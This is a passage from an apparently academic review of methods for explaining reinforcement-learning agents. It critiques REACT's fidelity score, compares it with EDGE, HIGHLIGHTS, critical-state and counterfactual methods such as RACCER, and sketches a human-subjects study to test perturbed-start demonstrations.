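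REACT's joint fitness prevents this because an exact copy of an existing run scores zero. The explanation fits the arm less well, since there the same search beat random starts on all three policies. Copies may be harder to produce in that task because every single-bit change moves the gripper, while many such changes on a board leave the agent in the same cell. Counting the distinct starts in the final sets would test the idea.

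A search that properly maximised fidelity could not score lower on fidelity than REACT. So REACT's lead over this search on the boards, whatever its cause, is not evidence that the joint fitness captures fidelity better than fidelity itself does.

### Fidelity in other research

Elsewhere, fidelity usually means that an explanation accurately describes the agent. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) explains an agent by marking the steps of an episode that contributed most to the episode's final reward. It trains a model to predict that reward from recorded episodes and marks the steps with the most weight in the prediction.

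To test it, they take the longest unbroken stretch of important steps and replay the recorded episode up to that point. They then replace the agent's actions with random ones for the length of the stretch, and let the policy finish the game. If the stretch has $l$ of the episode's $T$ steps and the final reward changes by $d$, out of a largest possible change of $d_{\max}$, the score is

$$\log\frac{l}{T}-\log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}}.$$

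A low score is good because it means disturbing a few steps changed the result a lot. If random actions in 5 of 100 steps turn a win into a loss and change the reward by the largest possible amount, the score is about −3.0. If random actions in 20 steps change the reward by half as much, the score is about −0.9.

An explanation that identifies certain steps as important is wrong if taking random actions in those steps makes no difference. REACT's score can't be checked in a similar way, because a spread of returns isn't a claim about the policy.

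Guo and colleagues also used their explanations to find the 30 steps that were most often important in 2,000 games an agent had won. They then forced the agent to act randomly at those steps in 500 new games. In the video game Pong, its win rate fell by 65 percentage points, compared with 20 to 30 for steps chosen by other methods. In two simulated contests between robots, the win rate fell by only one or two points more than with the best alternative. How useful the explanations are evidently depends on the game, which could not be seen from a fidelity score alone.

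Other studies have adapted the test. *RICE* (2024) reverses the signs, so a high score is good. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers commonly remove whatever an explanation marks as critical and measure how much performance drops. They may also remove what it marks as unimportant, which should have little effect.

The REACT papers have already caused some confusion about the word "fidelity". *ReShap* (2026) cites the journal version of REACT for the idea that fidelity measures how well a simplified copy of a policy covers the original, then defines its own fidelity score as the percentage of states in which the copy and the original choose the same action. Every REACT demonstration would score 100% by that definition, because the original policy chooses all the actions in it. The fidelity scores in the two papers therefore measure different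 things.

An analyst could give a demonstration set a test inspired by *EDGE*: take starts that are not in the set, predict from the most similar demonstration whether the agent will succeed, and then run the policy to count the correct predictions. Suppose the agent fails from 12 of the 81 cells on the flat board. With a set that shows only successes, the analyst would always predict success, which is correct for 69 cells, or 85%. A better set would have to exceed that figure. If the policy succeeds everywhere, a set of ten successes would lead to correct predictions for every cell, so it would get a perfect score instead of one near zero.

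### Results that don't depend on the score

Both grid policies look faultless from their training starts but fail from other cells. The agent stands still on the flat board and falls into holes on the other. These failures are visible in the runs, however the runs were selected. The wider coverage on the board with holes is also an advantage over ten random starts, though as many random runs as selected ones might have provided it.

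The case for REACT on the robot arm is weaker. REACT found much more variation than random starts only in the policy that mostly fails, and ten random runs would make it obvious that this policy is bad. For the two policies that someone might consider using, ten random starts gave slightly more variation than REACT's selection. In the 2024 comparison, the clearest difference between the policies was that one moved the gripper at least six times as far as the others, which was already visible in ordinary runs from the usual start.

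## What people learn from selected demonstrations

Altmann and colleagues did not test REACT's demonstrations on people, because they consider usefulness specific to each task. But an evaluator can ask "what will the agent do from here?" in nearly every task, even if the answers differ. Altmann and colleagues argue that ten runs on the holey board would let a person assess the policy properly, and they say in the abstract of their 2026 article that their trajectory selection significantly improves interpretability. Their evidence comes from measurements of the runs, such as the fidelity score.

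REACT is not unusual in this. In *Objective Metrics For Human-subjects Evaluation In Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) complain that researchers in the field routinely leave people out of their evaluations. When researchers do include people, they often ask only for opinions, such as how confident someone feels. Gyevnar and Towers want tests of what people can do with an explanation. A few groups have run such tests on a related kind of demonstration, made of moments picked from an agent's ordinary runs.

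### Clips from ordinary runs

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) introduced an algorithm that runs an agent for 50 games and saves clips of the five most important moments. A moment is important if it has a large $\Delta Q$, the gap in estimated future reward between the best and worst actions. Each clip lasts 40 steps, most of them leading up to the moment. Clifford and colleagues later used $\Delta Q$ to rank trajectories.

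The test of the selected clips used three agents that had trained on a version of Ms. Pac-Man for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Their average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. Forty people watched clips of two agents at a time, without seeing the scores, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice. For comparison, they also judged agents from random clips and from the first clips of a game, which are what someone would see if they watched from the beginning until they ran out of time.

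A second experiment, with 48 people, added a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The original algorithm replaces the least important clip with a new moment, whereas the variant makes the new moment compete with the clip it most resembles, much as starts compete within a bin in MAP-Elites. Less important moments can therefore stay if they look different.

| Clips compared | Participants | Odds ratio for choosing the better agent |
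|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS against first clips | 40 | 12.09 |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 40 | 2.38 |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 48 | 3.06 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips | 48 | 5.15 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against HIGHLIGHTS, two weakest agents only | 48 | 4.2 |

An odds ratio of 2.38 is a useful but not enormous gain. If people who watched random clips chose the better agent 60% of the time, their odds of choosing it would be 1.5 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 2.38 gives about 3.6 to 1, or a 78% chance.

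The first clips were particularly misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, which should have been the easiest comparison. Participants often called the best agent risky, so Amir and Amir suspect that it takes more risks early in the game. Ordinary footage can therefore also give a false impression if it all comes from the same part of a run.

Variety helped only with the hardest choice, between the two weakest agents. Participants often explained that choice by citing a clip in which a ghost catches the weaker agent or the stronger agent eats ghosts. The benefit from variety is the closest thing to human evidence for REACT's emphasis on diversity. But the clips in HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also had to show important moments, so the experiment tested variety combined with importance, whereas REACT's score has no measure of importance.

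In the second experiment, people picked the better agent more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but felt no more confident in their choices. Amir and Amir think this may be because viewers don't know what the clips leave out.

HIGHLIGHTS also depends on the agent's estimates of future reward, which may be wrong if the agent has trained only briefly. Participants significantly preferred HIGHLIGHTS clips to the others only for the best agent. For half-trained agents like those on REACT's boards, a score that doesn't use these estimates may well be safer.

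### Trust and critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, also look for situations where the choice of action matters greatly, but they subtract the average value of all actions from the value of the best one. Suppose a car has four possible actions. In one situation, three are worth 10 and the fourth is worth −90. In a second, one is worth 10 and the other three are worth −90. A careless choice is far more likely to be disastrous in the second situation. HIGHLIGHTS gives both situations a score of 100, while Huang and colleagues' measure gives the first 25 and the second 75.

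One study showed 60 people how two policies drove on a simulated highway. One policy had trained for 10,000 rounds and crashed about once in 700 steps, while the other had trained for 3,000 and crashed about once in 640. The crash rates were close, but the less trained policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other could handle. One group of participants saw ten critical states for each policy. To avoid near-duplicates, the researchers sorted the most critical states into ten clusters and took one from each. Another group watched one minute of continuous driving by each policy, and a third saw what the policies did in random states.

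Participants then looked at new traffic situations and rated how likely they would be to take over the steering. Only those who had seen critical states rated themselves significantly more likely to take over from the worse policy than from the better one ($p=0.001$). They also reported trusting the worse policy less, but this difference was not significant.

The same group was also less willing than the others to take over from either policy. That reluctance is desirable with the better policy, but the worse one fails in at least two of the seven situations where the choice of action mattered. Good demonstrations may raise trust in a bad policy as well as a good one, so an evaluator has to check whether people intervene in the right situations.

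In an earlier experiment with 72 people, Huang and colleagues put together sets of critical states from the game Pong by hand, each with at most one flaw. People's trust fell sharply when a set showed the policy taking a wrong action, but their ratings did not fall significantly when a set left out an important situation that the policy hadn't learned to recognise. A demonstration set that happens to contain no failures will probably reassure people, whatever it omits, which is a good reason to search for failures before choosing what to show.

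### What viewers do with the examples

In 2020, Sequeira and Gervasio proposed a broader set of criteria called interestingness elements. According to Altmann and colleagues, the method considers how often a situation occurs, how certain the agent is, how the value of its situation changes, and which sequences of events stand out. It then assembles a video from sequences that are far apart. REACT's joint fitness also includes certainty and distance, so the two methods differ more in where they search than in what they search for.

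Lage and colleagues asked in 2019 how viewers use examples of an agent's behavior to predict what it will do in a new situation. Viewers might work out the agent's goal and then reason about how to reach it, or they might expect the agent to do what it did in similar situations. According to Altmann and colleagues, summaries designed for reasoning from similar situations helped more when the task was unfamiliar.

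If that holds generally, the best demonstrations depend on who is watching, as the 2017 study of driving styles also suggested. On the flat board, a newcomer who expects the agent to behave similarly in neighbouring cells would benefit from runs that cover the whole board, and REACT's grid experiments suit this viewer. Someone trying to work out the agent's goal would need to see runs in which the target has been moved.

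### Old runs and new ones

All of these methods select from runs the agent has already made, whereas perturbing the start creates new ones. This is most useful when ordinary runs are all alike. On the flat board, a deterministic policy makes the same run from its training corner every time, so no selection of clips could show that the agent stands still when it starts elsewhere. In Ms. Pac-Man, by contrast, the ghosts move partly at random, so 50 games contain many different situations.

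Clips from ordinary runs have the advantage that everything in them happened under normal conditions, so there is no doubt that the situations are fair and can arise. The analyst can also count how often similar moments occur. Viewers can't tell this from the clips, because the selection favours dramatic moments, so highlights, like unusual starts, may misrepresent the agent's usual behaviour. Amir and Amir therefore recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is, so that they don't give single events too much or too little weight.

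REACT also shows complete trajectories. Altmann and colleagues prefer these to clips, which they say patch together sequences that may be unrelated. A complete run also shows how things end. If a 40-step clip shows an agent standing against a wall, the viewer can't tell whether it stays there until time runs out. On the flat board, complete runs can be quick to watch because direct runs to the target are short, but ten complete runs of a long video game could take hours.

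The studies with people don't settle whether short excerpts or longer recordings work better. Huang and colleagues' ten critical states worked better than a minute of continuous driving, but the researchers had carefully selected the states and not the minute, so selection rather than length may explain the difference. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav et al., 2025) cuts recorded runs into segments and groups those that show the same recurring behaviour. Across four environments, people preferred the resulting explanations to ones based on whole trajectories. But people can prefer an explanation without learning more from it, as the mismatch between confidence and correct choices in Ms. Pac-Man shows.

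For long tasks, a reasonable compromise is to start the agent from a perturbed state, record the whole run, and show only the part where its behaviour changes and the ending. Comparing these excerpts with the full recordings would separate the effect of length from the effect of selection.

### Showing the alternatives

Another way to explain a run is to show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Clifford and colleagues do this with the best run from the top of their ranking. At each step, they force the agent to take a different action and then let the policy continue. Each alternative is in effect a run from a changed start, one action away from the original path.

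In Acrobot, where a two-part arm has to swing its tip up to a given height, every alternative took longer than the original run. Clifford and colleagues see this as a strong answer to "why this path and not another?" But they had deliberately picked a run with an excellent outcome, so it is not surprising that changing one action made it worse. When they ranked the runs by $\Delta Q$ alone, some alternatives were shorter than the chosen run. The first comparison reflects the quality of the original run more than the policy in general, and they did not test whether it helps people.

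A single forced action may also change too little to be informative. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) describes a study that took its examples from 200 simulations of each agent. The researchers first tried choosing the states where the agent's actions differed most in value. In those states, the agent had such a strong incentive to return to its original path that the alternative run looked almost identical to the real one. Similarly, an agent forced back one cell on the flat board could step forward again and reach the target in 18 moves instead of 16. If the agent starts on the far side of the board instead, it has no original path to return to.

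Conversely, *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) starts with an action that the user names and the agent did not take, then searches for a nearby state in which the agent would take it. Such a state is called a counterfactual explanation. For a rejected loan application, a counterfactual explanation might be "you would have got the loan with a higher income". RACCER favours states that the agent can reach in a few steps, by actions it would probably choose, and where the named action remains likely despite chance events.

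The researchers tested RACCER on a five-by-five board where an agent has to shoot a dragon, with trees and walls in the way. For each of two agents, people saw ten states, the agent's action in each, and two counterfactual states. They then predicted the agent's action in ten new states without help. One group saw RACCER's counterfactuals, and the other saw those from GANterfactual-RL, which uses a neural network to generate altered states without checking how the agent could reach them. After the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, the RACCER group had 63 people and the other had 58.

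| Measure | RACCER | GANterfactual-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the agent's action | 76.19% | 70.94% |
| Correct choices between the two agents | 53.17% | 58.62% |

The difference in predictions was statistically significant ($p=0.0185$) but amounts to about one more correct answer in 20. People also had to choose which agent to use to keep costs low and which to use to finish quickly. Neither group did much better than guessing, which would have been right half the time. People can evidently learn to predict most of an agent's moves without seeing what distinguishes it from another agent, so a study that measures only one of these skills may miss a failure in the other.

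People rated RACCER's explanations as more useful, detailed and complete, though not more trustworthy. The other results were less clearly positive than these ratings.

Both groups saw counterfactuals, so the study can't show whether either kind is better than none. GANterfactual-RL may also have been easy to beat. In a separate automated test on the same game, the agent took the named action in all of RACCER's states but in only 58% of GANterfactual-RL's, so RACCER's lead of five percentage points in the study is modest.

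RACCER also covers only part of what perturbed starts can show, because it searches for states the agent can reach by its own actions. On the flat board, it could never produce a state where the target has moved. It suits someone with a specific question, such as why the agent didn't shoot, while perturbed starts are better for someone who doesn't yet know what to ask.

### A test for perturbed starts

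Tests with people take time and money, so some researchers look for substitutes. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) rewrite policies as simple programs, then measure each program's size in bytes and the time it takes to compute an action. They use these measures as proxies for how easily a person could read the policy or work through it by hand, and report that they lead to similar conclusions as user studies. They also mention a proposal by Bashir and colleagues to have a large language model explain such programs and to measure its perplexity, roughly how uncertain the model is about its text.

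None of these measures can distinguish a good demonstration set from a bad one, because the policy stays the same whichever runs people watch. REACT needs a test with people. The RACCER study, in which participants see examples and then make predictions, is a good template.

The evaluator would begin with two policies that do equally well from common starts but differently from rare ones. One way to get them is to plant a fault, so that the evaluator knows the right answer. Gajcin and Dusparic note that Olson and colleagues' altered Atari frames helped people recognise agents that relied on pixels inserted into the image. Ordinary starts should vary at least slightly. Otherwise the ordinary demonstrations would be ten copies of one run, and almost any other set would be more informative.

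One group of participants would watch ten runs of each policy from perturbed starts selected by REACT. Another would watch ten runs of each policy from ordinary starts, sampled as often as they occur in use. Both groups would have the same viewing time and a note on how common each start is, but they would not see the scores. A third group would watch ten runs from random starts, to test whether any benefit comes from REACT's search or just from changing the start.

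Everyone would then see pictures of 20 new starts, ten common and ten rare, and predict whether each policy will succeed and where it will end up. The evaluator should draw these starts independently of REACT's score, or the questions would resemble one group's examples more than the others'. The rare starts should include about as many failures as successes, so that nobody can do well by always giving the same answer. Finally, participants would choose which policy to use and receive a small payment for choosing correctly.

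The evaluator should report the results for common and rare starts separately. Suppose 2% of real episodes begin from rare starts, and the groups predict as follows:

| Demonstrations | Correct, common starts | Correct, rare starts | Correct, weighted by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 50% | 94.1% |
| Perturbed | 93% | 75% | 92.6% |

If every mistake counts equally, a loss of two points on common starts outweighs a gain of 25 points on rare ones. The perturbed demonstrations are better overall only if a mistake about a rare start matters at least four times as much as one about a common start. That could easily be true for a robot that might injure someone from a rare start, but it probably isn't for a game-playing agent.

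Testing how well people choose between policies would take more participants than these studies recruited. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 75% correct, an evaluator would need about 150 people in each group if each person made one choice. It would be better to test several pairs of policies, because a single pair might happen to suit one method. The evaluator should also run REACT's search more than once, because one lucky set of ten demonstrations could decide the result.

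The results would clearly support perturbed starts if people who watched those demonstrations predicted behavior better from rare starts and no worse from common ones, and more often chose correctly between the policies. If people did just as well with random starts, the results would still support changing the start, but not REACT's search method. The study could also test the fidelity score by including demonstration sets with high and low scores. If people predicted no better after watching the high-scoring sets, there would be little reason to keep using the score.

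The result would count against the method if people who watched the selected demonstrations predicted the agent's behavior from rare starts no better than people who watched ordinary runs. It would also count against the method if they began to expect failures from common starts where the agent nearly always succeeds, because the demonstrations would then have misled them about most of what the agent does. The worst outcome would be if people became more confident without predicting any better, since they might then trust the policy in situations where it fails.
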